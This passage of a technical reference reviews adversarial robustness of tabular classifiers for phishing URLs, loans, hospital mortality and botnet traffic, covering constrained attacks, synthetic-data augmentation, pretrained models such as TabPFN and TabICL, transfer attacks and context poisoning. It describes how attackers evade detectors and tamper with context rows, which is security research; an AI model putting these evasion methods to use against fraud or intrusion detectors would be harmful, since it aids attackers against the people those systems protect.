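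The more recent *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) tests a plain multilayer perceptron, which TabularBench leaves out. Baviskar trained a small one on credit data, using PGD with limits on single features but no rules between them. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack from about 0.658 to 0.666 and the AUC on clean data from 0.735 to 0.743, so the attack lowers AUC by 0.077 with or without adversarial training (this reference's arithmetic). The predicted probabilities became more reliable under attack, with the calibration error falling from about 0.08 to 0.03. The evidence is thin because it comes from one network and a much smaller attack budget, and the paper's reference list still contains a placeholder. Its use of AUC under attack is still worth copying because that measure doesn't depend on the threshold.

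An obvious next step is to train on valid rows. TabularBench's software already supports this, and Simonetto and colleagues include an example that fine-tunes a TabTransformer with CAA. Computing time is the main obstacle. On the loan data, a CAPGD run takes 1 to 5 seconds and a MOEVA run takes 49 to 124 seconds. If each run covers 1,000 rows, one pass through the 915,000 training loans would take 15 to 76 minutes with CAPGD and 12 to 32 hours with MOEVA (this reference's arithmetic). Training takes many passes, so CAPGD is the more practical choice, but it would be of little use on the botnet data, where it flipped no rows.

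### Does better clean performance now mean better robustness?

Simonetto and colleagues found that clean recall and robust accuracy correlate after adversarial training on the loan data as well as the botnet data. On the loan data, the coefficient rises from 0.15 to 0.76. If the correlation reflected a real link, a developer could choose a robust model by its clean recall, without running a computationally intensive attack.

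The published coefficients pool models trained with and without synthetic rows. The last two columns were recalculated for this report from the 102 adversarially trained models that pass the MCC filter.

| Dataset | Standard training, published | Adversarial training, published | Adversarial training, filtered | Clean recall and survival ratio, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
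| Loans | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Botnet | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Hospital | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

A few broken models account for much of the published correlation on three of the datasets. On the phishing data, a single TabNet with a clean recall of 0.8% and a robust accuracy of zero raises the coefficient from 0.47 to 0.70. A model that detects almost nothing on clean data also has almost no robust accuracy, so it adds a point at the low end of both measures and strengthens the correlation.

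Some of the remaining correlation is built into the measure. Robust accuracy equals clean recall multiplied by the survival ratio, so it can never exceed clean recall. After standard training, the survival ratios of the usable loan models range from 0% to 87%, and these differences hide the effect of clean recall. After adversarial training, 20 of the 27 usable loan models have a survival ratio above 90%, so their robust accuracy is necessarily close to their clean recall. Comparing clean recall with the survival ratio removes this effect, and on the loan data the correlation disappears.

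The hospital data is the exception. Removing one nearly collapsed TabNet raises the correlation from 0.79 to 0.95, and clean recall still correlates with the survival ratio at 0.61. The threshold may explain this too, because a model that flags more patients will catch more of those who die, and the attack will have to move those patients' inputs further to change the prediction. The usable model with the highest clean recall, an STG trained partly on synthetic rows, also has the highest robust accuracy, at 73.8%. But its recall is high mostly because it flags so many patients. It wrongly predicts death for about 35% of those who survive, and its AUC is the third lowest of the 26.

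## Does training on synthetic data add robustness?

Synthetic data doesn't reliably make these networks more robust. Among adversarially trained models that pass the MCC filter, by this reference's count, adding synthetic rows raised robust accuracy in 37 of 76 comparisons, lowered it in 35 and left it unchanged in 4. Individual effects can be very large. On the loan data, rows from a generator called CTGAN raised VIME's robust accuracy from 10.4% to 76.8%. On the phishing data, a mixing method called CutMix lowered STG's from 90.0% to 42.7%. Some of these changes are real, but others mostly reflect a shifted decision threshold.

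### Where the idea comes from

The motivation for training on synthetic data comes from image classification. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues argued that a classifier may need many more training examples to withstand attacks than to classify clean images. Adversarially trained image classifiers also tend to overfit, so they resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. In 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues reported that CutMix and images from generative models could both reduce this overfitting. Simonetto and colleagues applied both ideas to tabular data.

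Synthetic rows carry a risk that synthetic images mostly don't: a slightly odd loan may break the formula for its own instalment.

### Six sources of extra rows

Three of the generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces rows and a second learns to distinguish them from real rows.

- WGAN trains this pair with the Wasserstein loss, which measures how far the synthetic rows are from the real ones as a group. It wasn't designed for tables.
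- TableGAN adds a classifier that learns how the label relates to the other features, so that a synthetic row's label fits the rest of the row.
- CTGAN generates rows to order for a chosen category, such as a particular loan purpose. During training it picks categories by the logarithm of their frequency, so it sees rare ones far more often than they occur.
- TVAE is an autoencoder: it compresses rows into short codes, learns to rebuild them, and then makes new rows from random codes.
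- GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on one another and generates each feature from its neighbours in the graph.
- CutMix has no generator. For images it pastes a patch of one picture into another. For tables, Simonetto and colleagues take two rows of the same class and randomly mix half of their features.

CutMix can easily produce impossible rows. If one phishing URL has a 22-character hostname and another is 20 characters long in total, a mixed row may have a hostname longer than its URL. CutMix also cuts the correlation between any two features within a class to about half its real value, because the two come from the same parent row only about half the time (this reference's arithmetic).

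The team generated 100 synthetic rows for every real one, or 1,143,000 for the phishing data, and paired each real batch with a synthetic batch of the same size. In adversarial training, they attacked half the real rows and half the synthetic ones. If adversarial training without synthetic data attacks every row, as the original method for images does, then the comparison changes both the training data and the share of rows attacked.

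### Results with adversarial training

The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of every adversarially trained model, using 2024 figures from Simonetto and colleagues. A dagger marks a model that fails the MCC filter. There are no botnet results for GOGGLE.

| Dataset | Network | None | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 56.7 | 56.9 | 40.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 40.3 |
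| Phishing | RLN | 56.2 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 66.1 | 60.8 |
| Phishing | VIME | 69.8 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 68.6 |
| Phishing | STG | 90.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 42.7 |
| Phishing | TabNet | 91.8† | 89.6 | 0.0† | 89.9 | 87.2 | 66.5 | 89.7 |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 70.3 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 71.0 |
| Loans | RLN | 63.0 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
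| Loans | VIME | 10.4 | 53.0 | 53.7 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Loans | STG | 12.1† | 59.7 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 36.2 |
| Loans | TabNet | 0.0† | 0.0† | 11.4† | 0.0† | 0.0† | 100.0† | 0.0† |
| Hospital | TabTransformer | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.2 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 50.8 |
| Hospital | RLN | 66.6 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 100.0† | 71.1 | 69.1 | 59.9 |
| Hospital | VIME | 52.1 | 60.6 | 42.3 | 100.0† | 61.8 | 59.2 | 43.5 |
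| Hospital | STG | 45.2 | 46.4 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Hospital | TabNet | 58.4† | 99.2† | 100.0† | 100.0† | 100.0† | 100.0† | 37.4† |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.4† | 98.3† | – | 95.3 |
| Botnet | RLN | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 96.7† | 96.8† | – | 95.3 |
| Botnet | VIME | 94.0 | 95.2 | 85.5 | 100.0† | 100.0† | – | 94.3 |
| Botnet | STG | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 96.0† | 98.3† | – | 94.5 |
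| Botnet | TabNet | 0.2† | 0.0† | 1.4† | 100.0† | 100.0† | – | 0.0† |

No generator improves robustness in every case. Among usable models, TVAE has the best record, raising robust accuracy in eight comparisons and lowering it in three, but every botnet detector trained on its synthetic data fails the filter. TableGAN and CutMix each lower robust accuracy in ten of fifteen comparisons.

### Loans

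The next table adds what robust accuracy leaves out. All values are percentages, and the last two columns are this reference's arithmetic.

| Network | Synthetic data | Clean recall | Robust accuracy | Survival ratio | Good loans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | None | 65.5 | 10.4 | 16 | 35 |
| VIME | CTGAN | 78.9 | 76.8 | 97 | 53 |
| VIME | TableGAN | 56.3 | 53.7 | 95 | 30 |
| RLN | None | 69.5 | 63.0 | 91 | 39 |
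| RLN | GOGGLE | 67.8 | 32.0 | 47 | 36 |
| RLN | TVAE | 67.0 | 64.3 | 96 | 38 |
| STG | None | 15.6 | 12.1 | 78 | 6 |
| STG | CTGAN | 82.0 | 81.2 | 99 | 58 |
| STG | TableGAN | 62.7 | 60.1 | 96 | 33 |
| TabTransformer | None | 73.9 | 70.3 | 95 | 45 |
| TabTransformer | CTGAN | 79.5 | 78.5 | 99 | 54 |

Most of VIME's gain in robust accuracy is real. With CTGAN data, it rejects over half of all good loans, which inflates its robust accuracy of 76.8%. If it rejected only 35%, as it does without synthetic data, its robust accuracy would be about 62%, based on the bell-curve estimate from the discussion of adversarial training. With TableGAN data, VIME rejects fewer good loans than it does without synthetic data and still has a robust accuracy of 53.7%, so that gain doesn't come from rejecting more good loans.

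It's less clear that VIME gains because of the synthetic data. All six sources lift it to at least 52.9%, including CutMix, which only rearranges real rows. The loan data already has 915,000 training rows, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the 10.4% without augmentation. Since six quite different additions all fix the problem, the unaugmented run looks like the anomaly. It may have trained badly, or attacking too large a share of its rows may have hurt it. Retraining VIME on real rows with several random seeds would help settle this.

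RLN's drop in robustness with GOGGLE is harder to explain, because clean recall and false alarms barely change. The attack flips more than half of the bad loans that RLN catches, up from one in ten. WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and CutMix also make RLN less robust here, and only TVAE leaves it about as robust as before.

After adversarial training on real rows, STG rejected hardly any loans. Adversarial training with TableGAN data avoids this problem, and STG reaches 60.1% robust accuracy while rejecting 33% of good loans. With standard training on real rows, it had 53.6% robust accuracy and rejected 36% of good loans, so combining adversarial training with synthetic rows modestly improves both.

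### Why CTGAN raises recall

On the loan data, CTGAN is the best augmentation for clean performance only when measured by recall. After standard training, it gives TabTransformer, RLN, VIME and STG their highest recall of the seven data options, but also their lowest MCC. Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless call CTGAN the best augmentation for clean performance on every dataset, with both kinds of training.

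The likely reason is that CTGAN generates too many defaults. As part of their search for the cause of the collapses, Simonetto and colleagues compared synthetic loans from three generators using standard statistical tests. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so for a yes/no label it equals the difference between the two shares of "yes". It is 0.194 between CTGAN and WGAN and 0.289 between CTGAN and TableGAN. The t statistics for the label contain further information, because

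$$t=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]/n}}$$

depends on the default shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ themselves and not only on their difference. With samples of about 490,000 rows each, which the published rank tests imply, the default share comes out at about 8% for TableGAN, 18% for WGAN and 37% for CTGAN (this reference's estimate). The real share is 20%.

The networks' behaviour fits these estimates. After standard training, CTGAN data raises recall on the full test set by 2 to 18 percentage points for all four architectures, while TableGAN data lowers it for all four. A network trained on more defaults predicts default more often, which raises its robust accuracy without making it more resistant to attack. Anyone using a generator this way should first check the share of each class in its output, or generate each class separately in its real proportion.

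### Phishing URLs and hospital patients

CutMix makes STG much less robust on the phishing data. Its clean recall falls from 94.3% to 75.5% and its survival ratio from 95% to 57%. False alarms also fall, from 218 to 76 per 1,000 legitimate URLs, so the threshold accounts for part of the drop. But at that lower false-alarm rate, STG without synthetic data would, by this reference's estimate, have a robust accuracy of about 72% to 77%, well above the 42.7% it has with CutMix.

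The clearest gain on phishing URLs is RLN's with GOGGLE, from 56.2% to 66.1%. Its survival ratio rises from 59% to 70%, while its clean recall falls slightly, from 95.2% to 93.9%, and its false alarms stay at about 86 per 1,000. TabTransformer gains nearly as much with CTGAN, from 56.7% to 66.0%. Its survival ratio rises from 60% to 71%, with clean recall at about 93%, but its false alarms rise from 79 to 100 per 1,000, so some of this gain probably comes from the threshold.

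A generator can help one network and hurt another on the same data. Synthetic rows from GOGGLE help RLN on phishing but hurt it badly on loans, where they greatly help VIME and STG. A developer could not predict these differences from the published results.

On the hospital data, CutMix lowers the robust accuracy of all four usable architectures by 4 to 14 points. Its main effect is to make the networks less likely to predict death, so their clean recall falls even more. STG's recall drops from 62.6% to 53.2% and VIME's from 72.1% to 54.3%, while their survival ratios rise from 72% to 77% and from 72% to 80%.

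CTGAN has the opposite effect on STG, whose false alarms more than triple. Robust accuracy rises from 45.2% to 73.8%, as clean recall rises from 62.6% to 85.3% and the survival ratio from 72% to 87%. An STG with standard training and no synthetic data would probably reach 72% to 78% at the same false-alarm rate, so a lower threshold alone could match this result. The gain for VIME with TVAE is more convincing. Robust accuracy rises from 52.1% to 61.8% and the survival ratio from 72% to 86%, while clean recall stays at 72.1%. The small rise in false alarms would explain less than half of the improvement.

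### Can synthetic data replace adversarial training?

Simonetto and colleagues write that standard training with synthetic data can beat adversarial training without it, citing GOGGLE and CTGAN on the phishing data as examples. The claim appears in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version. To check it, this reference compared each architecture's six models that had standard training and synthetic data against its adversarially trained model without synthetic data, 30 comparisons in all.

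The augmented model wins only two of them, and both are TabNets. One is the TabNet trained with WGAN data, which blocks about three quarters of legitimate URLs. The other, trained with CTGAN data, has a clean recall of 99.4%, a robust accuracy of 94.8% and a survival ratio of 95%, but its overall accuracy is only 69.9% and it wrongly flags about 60% of legitimate URLs. The adversarially trained TabNet that they beat is just as unusable. No model trained with GOGGLE data wins, and the closest is TabNet, at 89.6% against 91.8%.

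The idea may still be right for TabNet, on better evidence than the paper offers. Here are its phishing models with standard training:

| Synthetic data | Clean recall (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Survival ratio (%) | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 11.0 | 12 | 45 |
| TableGAN | 89.6 | 87.8 | 98 | 184 |
| TVAE | 93.8 | 89.1 | 95 | 216 |
| GOGGLE | 93.2 | 89.6 | 96 | 229 |
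| CutMix | 95.4 | 89.3 | 94 | 237 |

All five models pass the MCC filter. If the first model's threshold were moved until it produced 184 false alarms, its robust accuracy would rise to between 12% and 30%, far below the 87.8% of TabNet with TableGAN rows. At the same false-alarm rate, the adversarially trained TabNet would have a robust accuracy of about 58% to 85%, and the adversarially trained STG about 87% or 88% (all three ranges are this reference's estimates). TabNet with TableGAN rows therefore does about as well as the best adversarially trained network on this data, even though it was not trained on attacks.

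These TabNets may be robust because they learned a simpler rule. Six of TabNet's augmented phishing models, three with each kind of training, have robust accuracies between 89.1% and 89.9%, and the attack that ignores the domain's constraints gives nearly the same figures. Models trained so differently would be unlikely to have such similar accuracies unless they relied on the same few features. The phishing data includes facts from outside services, such as whether Google indexes the site, and an attack can't flip a yes/no feature like that without exceeding the distance budget. The models' AUC also falls from 0.986 to between 0.934 and 0.956, as you'd expect if they had stopped using some finer detail.

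Something similar happens on the botnet data, where TabNet has no robust accuracy after standard training on real rows. Adding TableGAN rows raises it to 95.3%, with a clean recall of 95.3% and a survival ratio of 100%. TabNet's recall, precision and MCC are then identical to those of TabTransformer and STG, the two networks that may have learned one simple pattern in this data. Blurry synthetic rows might push a network towards coarse patterns that an attacker can't easily disturb.

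Training on synthetic data doesn't generally add robustness. On the loan data, without adversarial training, no synthetic source raises robust accuracy above 10.1% for TabTransformer, 2.0% for VIME or 0.5% for RLN, even though their clean recall stays between 52% and 77%. On phishing URLs, synthetic data from GOGGLE raises STG's robust accuracy from 58.0% to 74.5% but lowers RLN's from 10.8% to 3.9%. With this data, the two models have similar clean recall, 93.9% for STG and 93.6% for RLN, but their survival ratios are 79% and 4%.

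### How often does CutMix win?

According to the paper, CutMix is "often the best (in 7/20 scenarios)". The 20 scenarios pair each of four datasets with each of five architectures. The recount compares all the adversarially trained models in each pair by their mean robust accuracy under CAA. The highest wins, and a tie counts as a win for every tied model.

CutMix has the highest robust accuracy in none of the 20 pairs. It doesn't win any of the 20 pairs with standard training either. Many of the nominal winners are collapsed models with scores of 100%, so a fairer count leaves out everything that fails the MCC filter. Seventeen pairs then have at least one usable model:

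| Data | Wins |
|---|---|
| CTGAN | 7 |
| TVAE | 3 |
| GOGGLE | 2 |
| WGAN | 2 |
| TableGAN | 1 |
| No synthetic data | 1 |
| Four-way tie that includes CutMix | 1 |

It isn't clear where the published count of seven wins for CutMix comes from. The chart cited for it seems to leave out CTGAN, but without CTGAN, CutMix wins only one pair, TabTransformer on the loan data. The count may instead cover the seven pairs in which CutMix does at least as well as no augmentation, including a tie at 0% between two TabNets that approve every loan. Or the text may name the wrong method, since CTGAN wins seven pairs in the filtered count. Those wins aren't a reason to prefer CTGAN, because four of them are on the loan data or the hospital STG, where it mostly moves the threshold.

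Simonetto and colleagues also list four pairs of model and dataset in which adversarial training works best without synthetic data: STG on phishing, and TabNet on phishing, loans and hospital patients. The results in the appendix support this for the two phishing pairs. On the loans, the TabNet trained without synthetic data scores 0% because it approves every applicant. On the hospital data it scores 58.4%, and five augmented TabNets score higher by predicting death for every patient.

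### The search for the cause of the collapses

The paper's failed investigation of the loan rows generated by WGAN did not account for the fact that only TabNet collapsed on them. The paper's list of generators that bring the MCC to zero on the loan data, GOGGLE and WGAN, is also complete only for standard training. With adversarial training, TabNet's MCC on this data also rounds to zero with CTGAN, TVAE and CutMix.

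The tests compared the loan amount, term, interest rate, instalment, sub-grade and label between pairs of generators, but they could not be very informative with about half a million rows in each sample. At that size, almost any difference is statistically significant, and nearly every p-value is printed as 0.000. WGAN's labels are also an unlikely cause, because its default share, at about 18%, is the closest of the three to the real one.

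The detector that failed to tell WGAN rows from TableGAN rows must have been weak. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between the two generators' loan terms is 0.120, so a simple cutoff on that column alone would be right 56% of the time (this reference's calculation). The detector flags inputs on which a network has unusually low confidence, which is a poor way to compare two sets of plausible loans.

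Outside TabNet, 19 models fail the MCC filter, and 18 of them were trained on rows from CTGAN or TVAE (this reference's count). Fifteen of those 18 are botnet detectors that flag too much traffic, and the other three are hospital models that predict death for every patient. The generator clearly matters here, because the same architectures train normally on botnet rows from WGAN, TableGAN and CutMix.

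A surplus of botnet rows would explain the false alarms. The training data has only about 1,060 of them among 143,000 rows. If CTGAN picks the label by log-frequency, botnet traffic gets a share of

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}060}{\ln 1{,}060+\ln 142{,}000}\approx 37\%$$

instead of 0.7%. Whether this carries over to the finished rows depends on how the team sampled from the trained generator. TVAE doesn't use this sampling, so its failures need another explanation, perhaps that it reproduces such a rare class poorly. Simonetto and colleagues have released their synthetic data, so counting the botnet rows in it would be a quick first check.

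### Later work on synthetic tables

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study synthetic tabular data, but they mostly measure ordinary prediction rather than robustness. *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) tests four generators on health data and notes that thorough evaluations of augmentation for tables are scarce. It also cites earlier findings that some deep generators are unstable, which is consistent with the collapses in TabularBench. *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026) cites the image result by Rebuffi and colleagues, but warns that when data is scarce, each added record can have an outsized influence, and bad ones can harm the model. Its method therefore selects synthetic rows conservatively, whereas TabularBench feeds the generators' output to the networks at random. A selection step might have prevented some of the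 failures on the botnet data, which has few real rows to outweigh bad synthetic ones.

*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) uses "robust" in a different sense. Its method searches for synthetic datasets that are difficult for a pretrained model and trains the model further on them. The paper reports a gain of up to 6% in mean normalized AUC, which is a result about hard datasets, not about an attacker who alters rows.

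*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) addresses this question more directly. It notes that CTGAN and TVAE learn only from the data, and instead generates extra rows by attacking the trained network with the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack. It then adds these rows to the training set with their correct labels. This is close to adversarial training, but the attack doesn't follow the gradient as PGD does. The resulting rows target the network's weaknesses, whereas a generator trained without access to the network can produce such rows only by chance.

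## Does pretraining make tabular models more robust?

There is no good evidence yet that pretraining makes tabular models more robust. No one seems to have published a test that attacks the same tabular network with and without pretraining. The best-known pretrained models, TabPFN and TabICL, resist constrained attacks better than TabNet but much less well than STG. They also give attackers a second target because they classify each new row using labelled examples, which an attacker may be able to tamper with.

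### What a fair test would compare

VIME and SAINT pretrain on the same table that they later classify, without using its labels. VIME learns to find and repair damaged values. SAINT uses a contrastive task, in which it learns to represent a row and an altered copy of it similarly, and other rows differently. A fair test would train the same network twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and run the same attack on both at the same false-alarm rate. Both versions of VIME would need its consistency loss, which is part of the later training stage, not pretraining.

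TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained on many other tables, most of them synthetic. They normally keep the same weights for every new table, so without pretraining their predictions would be no better than chance. To test whether pretraining makes them more robust, a study has to compare two versions of the model with different pretraining, or compare the pretrained model with the same network trained from scratch on one table.

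A developer could also start from a network that is already robust, such as one that another lender has adversarially trained on its own loans. To test whether the robustness carries over, the developer would run the final training three times, starting from robust weights, ordinary pretrained weights and random weights, then attack all three networks in the same way.

### No control for VIME or SAINT

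VIME's middling scores in TabularBench don't show how pretraining affects its robustness, because Simonetto and colleagues didn't test VIME without pretraining. VIME beats RLN by almost 39 points on the phishing data after standard training, but the cause could be the masking task, the consistency loss, the layer sizes or the decision threshold. There also seems to be no published comparison of SAINT with and without pretraining under attack.

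In theory, pretraining could either increase or decrease robustness. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Non-Sequential Tabular Data* (2024) explains that VIME can detect that a feature has been masked when its value doesn't fit the features it normally correlates with. This ability might help against an attack that breaks such correlations. But the later training doesn't teach the classifier to treat a mismatch as a sign of an attack, and a constrained attack preserves at least the relations specified by the domain rules.

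*Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared adversarially trained image classifiers with and without self-supervised pretraining. Pretraining improved robustness by about 3% and nearly halved the training passes, but adversarial training in the final stage remained crucial. A gain of that size would be hard to detect in TabularBench, where architectures are often tens of points apart. For tables, *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) adapts masked pretraining to rows that the network reconstructs badly, which is a different problem from resisting an attacker.

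### How TabPFN and TabICL use their context

A tabular foundation model receives a set of labelled rows, called the context, together with the row to classify, called the query. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, describes how two recent versions, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, make a prediction:

1. The model turns every row into a vector. The vectors of the context rows include their labels, and the query's vector doesn't.
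2. The rows pass through a stack of attention layers, 12 in TabICL and 24 in TabPFN, where each row takes in information from the context rows.
3. TabICL feeds the query's final vector to a small MLP, which outputs the class probabilities. TabPFN compares the query with each context row and lets the rows vote.

In TabPFN's vote, context row $j$ has the weight

$$a_j=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_h^{\top}k_{j,h}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad P(y=c\mid x)=\sum_{j:\,y_j=c}a_j .$$

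Here $q_h$ represents the query and $k_{j,h}$ represents context row $j$ in one of $H=6$ parallel comparisons, each using vectors of length $d=64$. The weights add up to 1. If the phishing rows in the context receive 70% of the weight, the model gives the query a 70% probability of being phishing.

Pretraining teaches the network to do this for tables it has never seen. A random generator $\phi$ produces a synthetic table, which the training procedure splits into labelled rows $D$ and further rows $(x,y)$ to predict. Peroni and colleagues write the objective as

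$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(D,x,y)\sim\phi}\big[-\log g_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big].$$

Nothing in this loss rewards the network for keeping its answer when someone alters $x$ on purpose.

The trained model's prediction depends on its weights, the query and the examples in its context. An evasion attack changes the query. An attacker who can write to the database that supplies the context can instead change the examples, which affects the next prediction without any retraining.

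### TabPFN and TabICL under CAA

The main evidence on evasion attacks comes from *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, in which Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 and the first version of TabICL. They used the phishing, loan and hospital data from TabularBench, but not the botnet and malware data, which have more than the 500 features these models can handle.

The attacker knows the weights and the context but can change only the query. The CAA settings, including the five random seeds, match TabularBench's. The context held at most 10,000 rows, so TabPFN and TabICL used about 1% of the loans that the conventional networks trained on. To choose those rows, the team drew ten random samples, with and without balancing the classes, and kept the one that gave TabPFN the best validation MCC.

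Each cell below gives clean recall, robust accuracy under CAA and, in brackets, the survival ratio calculated for this reference. All values are percentages.

| Model | Phishing | Loans | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1 → 25.2 (26) | 59.7 → 9.0 (15) | 70.7 → 30.8 (44) |
| TabICL | 96.7 → 20.2 (21) | 59.6 → 10.2 (17) | 75.5 → 30.5 (40) |
| STG | 93.3 → 56.9 (61) | 66.0 → 52.6 (80) | 77.6 → 63.6 (82) |
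| VIME | 92.5 → 47.1 (51) | 67.1 → 2.8 (4) | 72.3 → 50.3 (70) |
| RLN | 94.4 → 10.6 (11) | 68.1 → 0.0 (0) | 77.5 → 60.9 (79) |
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 8.3 (9) | 70.2 → 5.6 (8) | 75.5 → 46.0 (61) |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 9.1 (10) | 67.5 → 0.3 (0) | 79.7 → 5.5 (7) |
| XGBoost | 97.4 → 16.3 (17) | 67.9 → 10.3 (15) | 80.4 → 35.7 (44) |
| Random forest | 95.9 → 48.3 (50) | 64.6 → 27.5 (43) | 49.3 → 11.0 (22) |

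On the loans, the two pretrained models are more robust than every other network except STG. On phishing URLs they are also less robust than VIME, and on the hospital data they are more robust than only TabNet. Djilani and colleagues conclude that tabular foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialized models, but their table supports this consistently only for STG. The two tree models faced a weaker attack, because only the MOEVA part of CAA works on them.

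Decision thresholds explain some of the gap on the hospital data, where TabPFN wrongly predicts death for about 13% of survivors and STG for about 21%. If TabPFN had STG's error rate on survivors, its robust accuracy would be about 35% to 44%, still far below STG's 63.6% (this reference's estimate, using the same bell-curve method as for adversarial training). VIME and TabICL can be compared directly because both wrongly predict death for 16% to 17% of survivors, and VIME's robust accuracy is 20 points higher.

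A longer search lowers robust accuracy further. On the phishing data, robust accuracy more than halves for both pretrained models when MOEVA runs for 200 generations instead of 50. A larger context makes little difference in most cases, but it sharply lowers TabPFN's robust accuracy on the loan data.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining. TabPFN also differs from STG in its architecture, in how much of the table it takes as input and in how it uses the labels.

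### Attacks that transfer

Attackers who don't know the model or its context can prepare altered rows on a substitute model. The table gives the target's robust accuracy, in percent, against four sources of altered rows. The "best conventional substitute" is whichever of the five networks and two tree models produced the rows that lowered that accuracy the most.

| Data | Target | Target itself | Best conventional substitute | Same model, new context sample | Same model, 10% of its context |
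|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 25.4 | 62.5 (XGBoost) | – | 62.2 |
| Phishing | TabICL | 20.3 | 17.5 (RLN) | – | 53.5 |
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 9.2 | 9.9 (VIME) | 32.6 | 46.0 |
| Loans | TabICL | 10.1 | 8.8 (VIME) | 27.9 | 43.4 |
| Hospital | TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 50.4 (XGBoost) | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Hospital | TabICL | 30.5 | 56.4 (TabTransformer) | 40.3 | 50.4 |

Hiding TabPFN's context seems to help on the loan data if the attacker builds a copy of TabPFN from other rows. But an attacker who trains a VIME model on the loan data does almost exactly as well as one who knows everything about TabPFN.

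The TabICL result on phishing URLs is a strong sign of gradient masking. CAPGD lowers TabICL's accuracy only to 82.9% when it uses TabICL's own gradients, but URLs altered to fool RLN lower it to 17.5%. CAPGD alone accounts for nearly all the damage to RLN, so RLN's gradients are more useful than TabICL's own for finding valid URLs that fool TabICL. The full CAA attack on TabICL leaves its accuracy at about 20%, which is above 17.5% and therefore overestimates its robustness. An evaluation that used only CAPGD would have made TabICL look like one of the safest models.

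Attackers can also use TabPFN or TabICL as a substitute for the model they want to attack, and they only have to supply labelled rows. On the hospital data, rows altered to fool TabICL cut XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7%, a larger drop than with any other substitute. STG loses less than four points of accuracy on rows altered to fool either pretrained model, on all three datasets.

### Defending the context instead of the weights

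Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning updates the weights on attacked rows, much like ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

$$\min_{\delta^*\in\Delta^*}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} l\big(h(x+\delta\mid X+\delta^*,Y,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the context rows and their labels, and $\delta^*$ is the defender's change to the rows. The procedure splits the context into five parts and uses one part as queries and the other four as context. It attacks selected rows in the query part with a budget of 0.3, then puts the altered rows back with their correct labels. It repeats this for each part in turn, for up to 20 rounds, and always starts the attack from the original row so that the changes don't accumulate.

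Robust accuracy under CAA, in percent, depends heavily on which attack altered the rows:

| Data | Model | No defence | Context, CAA rows | Context, CAPGD rows | Weights, CAA rows | Weights, CAPGD rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 25.9 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| Phishing | TabICL | 20.2 | 75.6 | 31.0 | 22.6 | 16.8 |
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 41.2 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
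| Loans | TabICL | 10.2 | 39.6 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 4.3 |
| Hospital | TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 31.1 | 25.7 |
| Hospital | TabICL | 30.5 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 32.2 | 14.8 |

The context defence beats fine-tuning in every comparison when its context is built from rows altered by CAA. A context built with CAPGD does worse than fine-tuning for TabPFN on phishing URLs, so the paper's claim that the defence does better "in all cases" is incorrect. Fine-tuning's weak results may partly reflect its very low learning rate of one millionth.

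The gains don't come from a lower threshold. On the loan data, TabPFN gains 32 points while the share of good loans it rejects rises by only about one point (this reference's arithmetic).

Altered context rows may work by giving the model similar rows to match an attacked query to. If the context contains an altered phishing URL labelled "phishing", a new URL altered in the same way will resemble it, and the model will copy the label. This would explain why the choice of attack matters so much. With a context built from CAPGD rows, TabPFN keeps 94.7% accuracy on phishing URLs against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, which also searches regions that CAPGD does not.

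The context built from CAA rows could have the same weakness against another attack. Djilani and colleagues tested it with CAA, the same attack used to build it, and ran the attack for the same number of generations. A harder test would use a longer search and altered rows transferred from RLN or VIME.

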